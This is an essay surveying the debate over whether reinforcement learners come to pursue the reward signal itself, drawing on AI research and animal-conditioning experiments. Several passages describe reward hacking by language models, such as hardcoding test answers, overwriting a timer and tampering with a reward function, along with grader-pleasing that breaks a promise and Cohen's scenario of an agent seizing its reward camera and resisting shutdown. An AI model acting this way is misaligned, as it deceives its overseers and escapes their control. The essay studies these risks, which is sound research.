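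The note limits the essay's claim to policy-gradient methods, but the essay's main examples are about people, including the pizza and the reason most of us don't become addicts. One reply to *When is reward ever the optimization target* points out that people use models of the world for their important decisions, so the limited claim does not cover them. If the human examples are good evidence, the claim must apply more broadly than the note says.

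Gwern objects that the claim fails even within its stated limits, because policy-gradient training can produce a network that has learned to track where reward is and pursue it. A simple training rule therefore does not guarantee a simple learner.

Turner still thinks the main lessons apply to learners with world-models, although he expects the set-up to affect which values they develop. A brain-like learner plans with its value function, as AlphaZero does, rather than with a search that scores everything by actual reward.

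### Reward hacking by language models

By 2025 language models were notorious for *reward hacking*. A model asked to write a function might put the tests' expected answers directly into its code. People asked Turner whether this refuted his view. He replied in December 2025 with *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, the follow-up that contains his stricter test for a reward optimizer.

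Turner traces the confusion to a 2016 definition of reward hacking by Dario Amodei and colleagues. The definition covered both specification gaming and trying to raise the reward number for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible value. Turner says his 2022 prediction was about raising the number, and that the reward hacking people have seen in language models is almost entirely specification gaming. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating hardcoding the answers to faulty tests as a learned habit, separate from wanting reward or wanting to be selected by training.

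Some cases are hard to classify as either score tampering or specification gaming. A commenter under Turner's follow-up recalled an AI that was told to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer to show zero seconds. This looks like tampering with the score. Another commenter preferred to treat the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make the overwrite specification gaming. For the robot, the equivalent would be putting a picture of a clean floor in front of the person's eyes.

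Turner's evidence that models do not pursue the reward signal comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. The result fits his prediction, but the experiment tested only tampering. Turner admitted that there were no data on models that simply choose actions because they bring reward, and that a model's written reasoning cannot settle whether it does this. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" might be expressing a goal, talking loosely about doing well, or imitating how AIs talk in stories.

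Seven months later, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI supplied some data of this kind in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewards a certain way of writing loops in code, while another authority, such as the model's developer, wants the opposite. The other set reverses the two preferences. If the copies then write loops differently, each following the grader, the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

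They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. As reinforcement learning went on, the models sided more with the grader, but their preferences between the other authorities stayed near zero. On a test in which a model has to break a promise to finish a task, the late version's honesty depended on which behaviour it thought the grader rewarded, much more than the early version's did. In a separate example, a late version of a model was asked for a random odd number, noticed stray text about a grader that rewarded even ones, and answered 4.

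That answer is close to choosing reward without the task, and the trend is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning strengthens only thoughts about the task. The result does not meet Turner's stricter test, because the models were not trying to alter the signal. Højmark and colleagues also include models that please the grader only as a means to something else. In the robot example, the result corresponds to a machine that attends to what makes the person press, but it gives little evidence about whether the machine would want the number if nobody pressed.

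Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He had reasoned that reward could become the main goal only if the system thought about reward early in training, when it would not yet know what reward was. He has withdrawn that argument for language models because they read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. The same correction applies to Byrnes's robot, which watches a lot of video before anyone presses the button. It would already know about buttons, and quite possibly about machines that people train with rewards.

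Several readers of the follow-up doubted that the distinction matters in practice. One argued that a deployed model usually has no reward signal left to overwrite, so a model that games its tasks and a model that aims for the reward number itself would mostly behave alike. Another replied that future systems may keep learning after deployment. A brain-like learner does so by definition, so it always has a reward signal to tamper with.

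### How new the point was

In a comment on the original essay, a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) wrote that the paper already contained the basic idea. The paper describes *mesa-optimization*, in which training produces a program that pursues goals of its own. These goals may differ from the one that training rewards, so the paper had already denied that a trained agent must want reward. Evan Hubinger, another co-author, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that mesa-optimization is named as the opposite of meta-optimization because the extra optimizer sits one level below the one that people expected.

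The co-author also said that the paper's account of deception makes no sense unless reward strengthens whatever computations are already there, which would make Turner's refusal to call reward an objective a choice of words. In the essay, Turner claims to go further than earlier work by predicting that trained agents will not strongly optimize any reward signal and by denying that reward encodes a goal. The prediction is substantive, but the denial is harder to separate from a dispute over terms, as the co-author suspected.

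The essay changed some readers' minds but left others unconvinced. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed it, had read about the idea in the 2019 paper without really understanding it, and said that Turner's version made it clear. Järviniemi later added that reward-seeking is entirely compatible with the essay's point and very likely to occur in some form. Turner reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, told an alignment workshop that reinforcement learning trains reward maximizers, and still disagreed after Turner sent him the essay. A commenter suspected that the two were talking past each other, with Bengio describing what the training process searches for and Turner describing what the resulting agent wants.

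The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx has since separated the same two roles for different reasons. His *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) compares a reward signal to the signal from the retina when we judge how far away something is. The retinal signal updates our estimate, but the estimate is of the distance, not the retina. He argues that reward is likewise evidence about an underlying quantity that the mind is trying to estimate, and that setting off the signal artificially would be like creating an optical illusion for oneself.

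He agrees with Turner that the signal is not the target, but he thinks it is evidence about a single fixed target, whereas Turner thinks many values grow out of experience. He adds that the learner's estimates of the target will not converge on the right thing if the signal is systematically misleading, as sugar is about healthy eating. A person who presses the button whenever the floor looks clean gives the robot this kind of misleading evidence about tidiness.

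### Whether both views hold for a robot that sees the button

Byrnes is right that the two views are logically compatible, since a builder may be able to deliberately create a desire that not every learner must have. He and Turner also agree about the reward signal. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, which Turner's essay quotes, Byrnes had already written that a learner that plans with a world-model is generally trying to do something, but generally not trying to maximize its reward signal.

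One reader of *Reward button alignment* compared the two accounts to two writers, one who enjoys writing and one who writes for money. Turner's robot, like the first writer, gets its reward directly from the task, while Byrnes's robot does the task for the reward that follows. The reader thought the first kind would be safer to build. Byrnes agreed, but thought it was harder to achieve than the reader, and probably Turner, believed.

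Turner's trash robot is an exception to a general rule, but Turner is also predicting that this particular machine, which knows what the button does, will have no reason to seize it. Turner does not say whether the robot sees the button being pressed. Suppose its camera faces the wall and everything else stays the same.

If the robot learns by policy gradients, the camera makes little difference, because the update strengthens the same movements whether or not the robot saw the button being pressed. Turner's prediction still holds, as long as the robot doesn't hit the button by chance.

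A brain-like robot, by contrast, needs only a few rounds to value the sight of a press more highly than the task, as in the earlier example. When it considers walking over and leaning on the button, its world-model predicts a press and its value function rates the press highly. This gives the robot a reason to seize the button without thinking about reward or credit assignment. The exploration argument doesn't rule this out, because even if the robot has never touched the button, it has seen a press before every reward it received.

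Turner could answer that his 2023 note excludes this robot. But he expects the lesson to carry over to learners with world-models, and for those he and Byrnes make different predictions. The size of the difference depends on the robot's history. If a press has followed every piece of tidying, the values of tidying and of the press end up nearly equal, which is consistent with Turner's view that the button would be a secondary concern. If the person misses half the trash the robot picks up, or rewards a different job each day, the press ends up with the higher value, and the robot becomes a reward optimizer by Turner's 2022 definition.

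Byrnes also makes the desire for the button sound harder to produce than his own theory implies. He speaks of carefully following instructions, but a robot with a camera, a person at the wall and a few rewarded jobs would meet several of his conditions by accident. Elsewhere he says that temporal-difference learning, when set up properly, leads by default to wanting conspicuous events that come just before reward. Most of the deliberate work is in removing rival drives, and that determines whether the robot wants anything besides the button.

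When the button is visible, then, a builder has to take precautions to keep the robot from coming to love the button. Turner's advice to keep the button out of reach would prevent an accidental press, but the robot could still watch someone else press it.

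## The view that a capable learner will pursue the reward signal itself

Byrnes and Turner disagree about the button, but neither expects the robot to care mainly about the reward signal itself. Other researchers think a sufficiently capable learner might well do so. Christiano argues from what training selects for, Michael Cohen and colleagues from what a careful reasoner would conclude about its own reward, and Gwern from how planning programs work.

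### What training selects for

Christiano made his argument in reply to Turner's essay. Suppose the robot does 100 jobs during training. In 90 of them, doing the job properly is the surest way to get the button pressed. In the other 10, the person judges badly and presses only if the floor looks clean. A robot that follows the rule "complete the task" earns 90 rewards, while one that follows the rule "choose what I expect to be rewarded", and understands the person well enough to foresee the mistakes, earns all 100. Training strengthens whatever earns more, so each of the 10 jobs where the rules differ favors the second rule.

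This also answers Turner's point about exploration. Turner's robot could finish training without ever hitting the button by chance. Christiano thinks it doesn't need to, because reward and task diverge in ordinary work unless the builder is extraordinarily careful in designing the reward.

Turner answered that selecting for something does not guarantee an agent that wants it. Evolution selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives passed on, but few people pursue that. Agents also often finish training well short of the highest possible reward. AlphaZero doesn't play perfect chess, and a game-playing program would probably never find a huge bonus that required 300 exact actions in a row.

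Christiano considers evolution a weak comparison. He says people have a fairly strong desire for thriving grandchildren, and more selection would strengthen it. Asked about the same comparison, Cohen pointed out that evolution selects traits only through real lives, and it has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A reinforcement learning program with a world-model can simulate unfamiliar situations and train on the results. That helps only if the program can also predict how much reward the simulated events would bring, so it matters a great deal whether the robot makes such predictions.

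Turner also wanted an account of how training would build the reward-seeking rule, beyond the fact that the rule scores well. An agent that learns to turn right at a maze exit has to tell exits from walls, so training gives it some representation of both. The task doesn't require it to represent the place in memory where the reward is stored. This is a good reason to doubt that the robot would learn to represent the stored number, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would represent the person who presses the button. In the 10 badly judged jobs, the robot can choose better by modelling what the person will think of the floor. Modelling the number adds nothing, because the press determines the number.

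A 2025 essay, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, generalizes Christiano's argument. Its principle is that a pattern of thinking gains influence over an AI to the extent that it causes behavior that gets the pattern selected. To apply this, one draws a diagram of causes and effects in training and asks how far an AI with a given goal would promote its own later influence. If reward alone determines influence, several quite different AIs can do as well as possible:

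- A reward-seeker does whatever it expects to earn the most reward.
- A schemer wants something in the long run, such as paperclips, and earns reward so that it will have power later.
- A patchwork of narrower drives can add up to the highest-scoring behavior without any one overall goal.

An AI that wants exactly what its developers intended scores lower than AIs with these other motives whenever the reward is flawed. But a high score does not show which of the other motives training has produced. The essay gives one reason to doubt the patchwork. A robot with separate drives for trash and dishes has no drive to guide it when the job is laundry, while a reward-seeker can work out what the person would reward. If training keeps presenting new jobs, it will keep strengthening the more general motive. Redwood Research adds that reward-seeking is a simple goal that does not require extra reasoning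 about further aims, although it finds the same advantages in other goals closely tied to selection.

On the other hand, narrow habits are quicker to compute, and an AI that is caught trying a trick early in training may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a May 2026 follow-up to the essay, says that the model leaves out how reflection and deliberation affect an AI's motives. That is a large omission for a learner that spends much of its time thinking about plans.

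In one example from the original essay, an AI might want a high number in the log files where a computer records its rewards. If it edits the log without changing the reward used in training, training doesn't strengthen that desire. But if its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both the logged number and the training reward, training strengthens the desire along with everything else that leads to passing.

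The press, the current and the number also always occur together in the 100 jobs, so a robot that wants any one of them can earn all 100 rewards. Christiano's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that the robot will care purely about tidiness, but it doesn't show that the robot is likely to prefer the number to the press.

### A message and what it refers to

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a capable learner may pursue the reward signal itself. They consider an idealized agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. We send it a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfies us, and it has to work out what. It may conclude that we were satisfied by the sending of the reward, and "no observation can refute that".

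Cohen explained the reasoning in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with either the *distal* hypothesis, that reward equals the number on the box, or the *proximal* hypothesis, that it equals the number the camera captures. Both hypotheses fit every reward equally well as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

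The agent can test which hypothesis is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. If the reward is 1, the distal hypothesis is wrong. The agent's best plan is then to control what the camera sees and keep everyone else away from the camera. Cohen expects such an agent to take over the world if it can, because more resources always make its control slightly safer, for example by protecting it from a comet.

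The robot's rival hypotheses would be that reward comes from a tidy room, a button press, a live wire or the number it receives. Pressing the button while the room is untidy would rule out the tidy room. Connecting a battery to the wire would rule out the button press, and writing a 1 directly into memory would rule out the live wire. The hypothesis that reward is the number received would pass every test the robot could make.

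Cohen doesn't insist that the agent would go all the way down the chain. When the podcast's hosts asked why it wouldn't just rewrite its own memory, he replied that doing only that would leave people free to shut it down, and that an agent already in secure control of its camera would have reason not to risk damaging its own computer.

Whether a test is worth making depends on how likely the agent thinks the proximal hypothesis is and how many rounds it has left. Suppose the test uses up 1 unit of reward and, if the hypothesis is true, controlling the camera would bring in 0.1 more per round than honest work. An agent that gives the hypothesis a 10% chance expects to gain 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per round, so the test is worth making if more than 100 rounds remain. With a million rounds left, it is worth making even if the probability is 1 in 50,000, but with five rounds left it isn't worth making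 at any probability.

Cohen lists six assumptions behind the argument and is open about where some of them fail.

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do. | A program with one narrow job may do it well without any such hypotheses. |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. | Cohen has designed an agent that violates this, and thinks it could be safe. |
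| The distal hypothesis does not start out far more plausible than the proximal one. | In chess, "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a story about a computer on planet Earth. |
| Experiments are cheap. | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards cannot spare the time. |
| Some course of action would secure control of the reward, and the agent can find it. | An agent that can only show text to one person in a sealed room may have no such option. |
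| A much more advanced agent beats a less advanced one if winning is possible. | Cohen considers this one clear. |

A builder might challenge the third assumption by staging a few trials with the paper and using a second button to mark those rewards as false. Cohen answers that the agent can change the proximal hypothesis to "what the camera sees, except when someone presses the second button", which is slightly more complicated but still fits all the data. He would like researchers to find out whether enough such complications would make an agent ignore the hypothesis.

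Cohen thinks his disagreement with Turner is partly about words. He takes "the chess program believes that reward comes from winning" and "the chess program just wants to win" to mean the same thing. He prefers the first description because it draws attention to the strong built-in bias the program needs to settle on winning. He also imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about what it should be doing, and it could interfere with that observation.

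All this describes an agent that treats its goal as an unknown fact and reward as evidence about it. A brain-like robot does not have to think this way. It might test whether a battery would set its number to 1 and find that it does, but that would teach it only how the wires affect the number. It would take the result as evidence about what it should want only if it already wanted whatever produces reward.

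### Whether planning programs optimize reward

Gwern's objection starts from Turner's 2023 note, which limits the claim in *Reward is not the optimization target* to policy-gradient methods. Gwern finds it odd to treat planning as an exception, since the AI systems people most worry about will surely plan, reason and search.

Gwern's main example is AlphaZero. To choose a move, it explores many continuations and averages their scores. Each score is the real result if the line of play reaches the end of the game, and the neural network's estimate otherwise. Suppose the network rates a position at 0.8 because of the captured pieces, and the next nine lines through that position all end in defeat, scored −1 each. The average falls to (0.8 − 9) / 10 = −0.82, and the program avoids the position. With enough search, the real results outweigh any mistaken estimate. Gwern therefore regards the network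 as a cache, a store of precomputed answers that saves time without changing the search's goal.

He also notes that when such programs are ahead at Go, they give up territory to make victory more certain, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin. A program that had merely learned to value territory wouldn't do that. But Turner had pointed out that much of AlphaZero's strength comes from the learned estimates.

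Gwern's other example shows how policy-gradient training can itself produce a network that tracks reward. A simple network chooses between two levers and learns that the left one gives a reward. If the experimenter then swaps the levers, the network keeps choosing left until further training slowly changes it. The experimenter can instead train a network with a memory through many swaps, giving it the history of its own rewards. After a new swap, this network chooses wrongly a few times, perhaps five, and then switches levers without any change to its parameters.

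These examples show that learners can pursue reward flexibly, but neither learner tries to wirehead. AlphaZero's model represents the board but not the computer. It scores imagined final positions by the rules of the game, so it cannot consider altering the stored result. Given a choice between a win that the computer will record as a loss and a loss that it will record as a win, its search would choose the actual win, which matches Cohen's view of chess. The lever network comes closer to wireheading because reward is among its inputs, but it can only pull levers.

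The robot is also in a worse position than AlphaZero. Its reward depends on someone else's judgement rather than on known rules, so it has to rely on what it has learned.

A former neuroscience researcher in the discussion extended Gwern's view to people, arguing that they do optimize for reward but are bad at it, and that a smarter planner would do it better. Most people say they would refuse the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give them a lifetime of ideal simulated experiences. The researcher suggested that they refuse because they vividly picture the family they would leave behind but fail to picture all the pleasures they would gain.

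Another participant replied that some very rational people knowingly give up reward for what they value most. The participant added that even if clever people did tend to chase reward, this would not make reward the target, just as a taste for classical music among clever people would not make classical music the target of musical taste. Neither side offered data, and people's refusals of reward are consistent with both views.

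### Judging the future by present values

The main reply to the view that capable planners will seek the reward signal is that this depends on how a planner scores an imagined future. A planner can score it by the reward it predicts. Marcus Hutter, a co-author of Cohen's paper, devised a theoretical agent called AIXI that does this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes AIXI as sending an action to its environment and receiving an observation and a reward in return. AIXI predicts the reward along with the observation, and chooses the actions with the highest predicted total reward. If it predicts that tampering with the signal would raise that total, it tampers.

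An *observation-utility agent*, by contrast, predicts what would happen and rates that future with the function it has now. It can foresee that a changed function would rate the same future highly, but it doesn't use the changed function to decide. Daniel Dewey proposed this kind of agent in 2011, and the alignment researcher Abram Demski has since used it to explain how a planner could avoid wireheading.

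Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, examine the same idea under the name *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function. The two scoring rules differ by one subscript:

Predicting reward: choose the plan with the highest total of R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Using present values: choose the plan with the highest total of R(Sₜ; Θₙₒw)

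Here Sₜ is the situation at time t, R gives the reward for it, and Θ is the settings of the reward function. The first rule uses the settings that will be in force at time t, while the second uses today's.

In the running example, an agent on a small grid pushes diamonds and rocks towards a goal area. It gets 1 for each diamond there and loses 1 for each rock. Suppose it can either deliver one diamond, or rewrite its reward function so that each rock earns 1 and deliver three rocks. If only the final situation counts, the first rule gives the diamond a value of 1 and the rewrite a value of 3, so the agent rewrites its function. The second rule values the diamond at 1 and the three rocks at −3, so the agent leaves its function alone.

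Everitt and colleagues say their design principles for preventing tampering work however capable the agent becomes. With a better world-model, the diamond agent would find more ways to rewrite its reward function, but it would still rate them all badly. This is the strongest reason to doubt that intelligence by itself leads to wireheading.

The protection has limits. Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the information that reaches the reward function as a separate problem. A robot that wanted a clean floor but judged floors by its camera image might still hang a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens. They also assume that the agent optimizes the objective its designers gave it, but whether the robot would do so is the question in dispute.

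Byrnes considers the brain-like learner similar to an observation-utility agent because it rates plans with its current value function. Unlike that agent, the learner has a value function that reward keeps correcting.

### The video, the button, the wire and the signal

In a 2025 exchange with Byrnes, a commenter argued that an agent's love of a button is too delicate to last. A very dumb agent will enjoy videos of someone pressing the button, because they look the same as real presses. A somewhat smarter one will care about the actual button. An even smarter one will realize that a wire runs from the button to its own reward circuit. The commenter doubted that anyone could engineer an agent to stop at the right level of "realness".

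Byrnes replied that the robot would learn from experience that the video isn't the real thing, just as it does with other red buttons, because no reward follows. He compared this to someone who has always loved jazz and puts some on while clinically depressed. She doesn't enjoy it, turns it off, and probably won't bother next time.

Byrnes was willing to assume that the robot understood the wire completely. In his example, the robot has a drawer full of similar buttons in its basement and often wires them up for its own projects. But if the robot thinks a press of the real, connected button is the best thing in the world, it will see cutting into the wall as a terrible idea, because that would destroy the button and brainwash the robot into no longer caring about it. Byrnes said that the robot is not making a mistake, since its preference is a matter of "ought" and not of "is". He compared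 this to his own case, saying that he considers himself fairly smart and doesn't want to take highly addictive drugs.

The commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the drug example. Perhaps people don't want cocaine because evolution did a great deal of learning beforehand and built in an attachment to real outcomes. An artificial learner with only its own reward to learn from would lack that attachment. Byrnes's example can't rule this out, since all humans have evolved brains.

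But the commenter's sequence treats two different kinds of change as one. The robot gives up the video because the expected reward doesn't arrive. It has no such reason to move from the button to the wire, because pressing the button still brings the expected reward. Greater intelligence lets the robot discover the wire, but something else would have to make it want the wire.

A robot that tried the wire would come to pursue the reward signal itself. Byrnes accepts that wireheading, like addiction, is an attractor, a state that is hard to leave once entered. Suppose pressing the button brings a reward of 10, connecting a battery to the wire would bring 100, and the robot knows both figures. Its learning rate is 0.5, and it has not yet learned to value anything about the battery.

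| How the robot rates a plan | Press the button | Attach the battery |
|---|---|---|
| By the reward it predicts | 10 | 100 |
| By its present values, before it has tried the battery | 10 | 0 |
| By its present values, after one try | 10 | 50 |

A robot that plans by predicted reward takes the battery as soon as it understands the wiring, while one that plans by its present values leaves the battery alone, though a single accident would be enough to change that. The zero in the table also favors Byrnes's argument. Current has flowed through the wire at every press, so a robot that was thinking about the wire then might already have come to like it, to a degree that depends on credit assignment.

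The answer therefore depends on whether the learner chooses plans by the reward it predicts or by the values it already has. Turner and another commenter disagreed on this point. Turner imagined an agent that has always earned a reward of 1 for raspberries and knows that a maze contains a blueberry worth 100. He thought it might stay out of the maze, since eating the blueberry would turn it into an agent that neglects raspberries. The commenter thought this made no sense, because an agent clever enough to foresee how the reward would change it could also foresee the reward, and would go and get it. The commenter bet that EfficientZero, a program that plans with a learned model, would go straight to the blueberry.

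That is probably right about EfficientZero, which learns to predict upcoming rewards and uses the predictions in its planning. A third participant defended Turner by describing an agent that foresees the same change but still chooses using a value function trained on raspberries. The robot in Byrnes's theory is like this second agent, so understanding the wire would not be enough to make it want the battery. If an engineer added a reward predictor and let the robot choose its plans by those predictions, it would attach the battery at its first chance.

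## Which event before the reward gets the credit

A robot that plans by its present values leaves the battery alone only if the wire hasn't already gained value. But current flows down the wire at every press, so the wire could get some of the credit for the reward. So could other things that happen just as regularly, such as the trash being in the bin, the person crossing the room, or an arm coming up. Byrnes's argument requires the press to get most of the credit, while Turner's requires the tidying to get it.

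### The thought that is active when the reward arrives

Byrnes says that, to a first approximation, credit goes to whatever thought is active when the reward arrives. This is because the value function takes the learner's current thought as its input. When its rating turns out too low, the correction raises the rating of only the concepts in that thought. The process is automatic and can go wrong. Someone who unexpectedly wins a prize may credit their hard work or the lucky underwear they were wearing.

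Which event gets the credit depends a lot on exactly when the brain assigns it. Byrnes imagines walking down the street, thinking about last night's television, when someone punches him in the back. If his brain assigned the blame at that instant, he would later expect a sore back every time he thought of the show. This mostly doesn't happen, so he infers that attention jumps to the blow before the brain assigns the blame. The same sequence would make the button more likely to get the credit. The robot may be thinking about the clean floor as the person reaches the wall, but a moving arm and a click would probably draw its attention to the press before it assigned the credit.

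Sometimes the window is much longer. Nausea puts people off whatever they tasted a few hours earlier. Byrnes cites evidence that the neurons representing tastes stay in a chemically marked state for several hours after they fire, and he suggests that the marked neurons get the credit. Such a mark is called an *eligibility trace*. Loh, Hurh and colleagues (2025) found in *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus* that the dopamine response to a taste changes once the animal has learned to avoid it. If an engineer gave the robot long traces, tidying could gain value directly from a reward that came much later, without waiting for value to move back one situation per round.

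Innate biases also affect which event gets the credit. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock and to feel sick at a taste that comes before nausea, but they don't easily link tastes with shocks or sounds with nausea. Byrnes suggests this is because each of the brain's learned predictors may receive only certain kinds of information, so that the one for nausea gets tastes but no sounds. By the same logic, if the robot's value function received input only from a camera aimed at the floor, it could not credit the button, even if the rest of the robot detected every press.

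Byrnes also expects the concept that comes first to have an advantage. Once the value function can predict the reward from one concept, the prediction error disappears, and a second concept gains no credit unless it predicts the reward better. He thinks this is related to blocking.

### Blocking

Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, studied rats pressing a bar for food. Occasionally a noise or a light came on for three minutes and ended with an electric shock. A rat that expected the shock pressed less, and Kamin measured this with a ratio that is 0.5 if the signal has no effect on pressing and 0 if the rat stops.

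One group of rats heard the noise before 16 shocks, and then got the noise and the light together before 8 more. When Kamin tested these rats with the light alone, they pressed almost normally, with a ratio of 0.45. Rats that had received only the 8 joint pairings almost stopped pressing, with a ratio of 0.05. Both groups had seen the light before 8 shocks, but the first group had learned almost nothing from it because the noise already predicted the shocks.

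The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner captured this in a rule in which all the cues present share one error:

change in V(cue) = α × [reward − total V of all cues present]

Suppose the robot sees five button presses, each with a reward of 10. The person then installs a green lamp that lights up whenever someone presses the button. The learning rate α is still 0.5.

| | Value of the press | Value of the lamp |
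|---|---|---|
| After five presses without the lamp | 9.69 | 0 |
| After one press with the lamp | 9.84 | 0.16 |
| After ten presses with the lamp | 9.84 | 0.16 |

The lamp gains a little value on its first appearance, because the press doesn't yet predict all of the reward. After that, the two values add up to 10, so there is no error left to correct. If the lamp had been there from the start, it and the press would each have ended up with 5.

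Pearce and Hall (1980) explained blocking by a change in how animals treat the cue, rather than by the missing error. They argued that animals stop learning about a cue when its consequences are unsurprising. Experiments on blinking in rabbits favor the missing error, at least for that kind of learning. Rabbits trained with a tone, and then with the tone and a light together, showed blocking, but they later learned to respond to the light just as fast as rabbits without that training. If the robot learns similarly, a blocked event can still gain value as soon as it predicts something the robot didn't expect.

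In Kamin's experiment, the noise and the light came on together. But the robot finishes its job before the press, and this order changes the result. Suppose a press is already worth 10 to the robot when it starts a new daily job, and the person presses the button every time the robot finishes.

If the robot has stopped thinking about the job by the time of the press, blocking doesn't occur, and the job's value rises towards 10 without costing the press anything. If the robot is still thinking about the job when the press comes, both concepts are active and share the error, and the value moves from one to the other:

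| | Value of the job | Value of the press |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 0 | 10 |
| After round 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| After round 3 | 5.78 | 4.22 |
| After round 10 | 9.44 | 0.56 |

In each round, the finished job gains value because a press follows. When the press arrives, the values of the job and the press together predict more than 10, so the correction lowers both. The job's value recovers in the next round, but the press's value cannot.

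This is roughly the outcome Turner expects, and it follows from Byrnes's own rule. But it happens only if the job is always the same and the person always presses the button. If the person presses only half the time, the job and the press end up with about equal credit. If every job is new, the press's credit settles at about 6.7 and no job gets more than about 3.3.

### Rats that want the signal for food

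Animal experiments can show whether a cue becomes desirable or only informative. In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (2011), Flagel, Clark and colleagues pushed a lit lever into a rat's chamber for 8 seconds, withdrew it and immediately dropped a food pellet into a tray. The rat didn't have to do anything to get the food. Each session had 25 pairings, and training lasted 6 to 12 sessions.

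Some rats, called *sign-trackers*, ran to the lever and handled or bit it, and went to the tray only after the lever disappeared. Others, called *goal-trackers*, waited at the tray while the lever was out, before the food came. Flagel and colleagues mostly used two lines of rats bred for how actively they explored a new place, because one line reliably becomes sign-trackers and the other goal-trackers. Both lines learned at the same rate.

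The day after training ended, the rats could poke their noses into a hole to bring the lever back for two seconds, without food. Both lines did this more than rats that had received levers and pellets at unrelated times, but the sign-trackers worked harder for it. Although the lever had predicted food equally well for both lines, it was much more attractive to the sign-trackers.

Goal-trackers are a problem for the simple reading of Byrnes's rule, on which any conspicuous event that reliably comes just before a reward becomes strongly desirable. They saw the same lever as the sign-trackers, just before the same food, but mostly treated it as information. A brain-imaging and eye-tracking experiment with 129 men found some evidence of a similar division in people. The usual interpretation is that sign-trackers rely more on stored values and goal-trackers more on a model of what leads to what.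 A brain-like learner has both, so we can't tell from the rats alone whether the robot would behave like a sign-tracker or a goal-tracker.

It is also unclear which part of the experiment corresponds to the button press. If the pellet corresponds to the robot's reward, the lever corresponds to the press, and a goal-tracking robot would see a press before every reward without coming to want presses very much. But a rat can see, smell and taste a pellet before the reward signal arises in its brain, so the pellet could instead correspond to the press. The lever would then correspond to something earlier, such as the person walking to the wall. On this reading, goal-trackers behave as Byrnes expects, while sign-trackers have become attached to an event that comes too early.

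*Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports that sign-trackers keep approaching the cue after the food has been made less appealing, while goal-trackers lose interest in the tray. A robot that learned like a sign-tracker might stay interested in the person's approach after the button had stopped working. This result is less secure than the division between sign-trackers and goal-trackers, because *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* notes that a later experiment called it into question.

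### Raccoons that kept the coins

The rats in these experiments did not have to work for their food, whereas the robot has a task to do. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), the psychologists Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals commercially, described trying to train a raccoon to put coins in a box for an advertising display. They first rewarded it with food for picking up a single coin, which it learned easily. When they then required it to drop the coin in the box, it rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out again and held on to it for several seconds before letting go.

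The problem was much worse with two coins. The raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box, and the habit grew stronger although it earned no food. The Brelands had to abandon the display. They had similar trouble with pigs that carried large wooden coins to a piggy bank. The pigs learned quickly, but after some weeks they began dropping the coins on the way and rooting at them. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins roughly six feet, and making the pigs hungrier didn't help.

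Both animals became more interested in an object from the task than in finishing the task and eating. This partly fits Turner's view, because the animals kept doing part of the work even when it lost them food. But the trainers wanted coins in a box, so the training failed. The equivalent for the robot would be picking up trash and not letting go of it.

The Brelands attributed the misbehavior to instinct. Raccoons rub and wash their food and pigs root for theirs, and coins that led to food brought out the same movements. Instinct explains why each species misbehaved in its own way, which a general rule about timing doesn't. A robot without such instincts has no particular reason to hoard trash, so the raccoons show more about innate biases than about which event gets the credit in a learner without them.

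### Cues followed directly by brain stimulation

In *Dopamine neurons create Pavlovian conditioned stimuli with circuit-defined motivational properties*, Saunders, Richard and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment much closer to the button case because it left out the food. They altered rats' dopamine neurons so that laser light from an implanted fiber made them fire. A lamp and a tone came on together for 7 seconds, and the laser ran for the last 5. This cue was the last thing the rat could see or hear before its dopamine neurons fired, just as the press is the last thing the robot sees before its number changes.

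The result depended on which neurons the laser reached. When it stimulated the ventral tegmental area, a small midbrain region, the rats came to approach the lamp. Later, with the laser off, they pressed a lever just to turn on the lamp and tone. When it stimulated the neighboring substantia nigra, the lamp and tone made the rats move vigorously, often in circles, but the rats didn't approach or work for them. Both groups worked equally hard for the stimulation itself.

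Rats that received the cue and the laser at separate times, about 80 seconds apart on average, learned no response to the cue. So the effect of the stimulation depended on what it followed, as Byrnes's rule implies, rather than making everything in the chamber attractive. In a further experiment, one second of laser at the end of the cue was enough to produce the conditioned movement.

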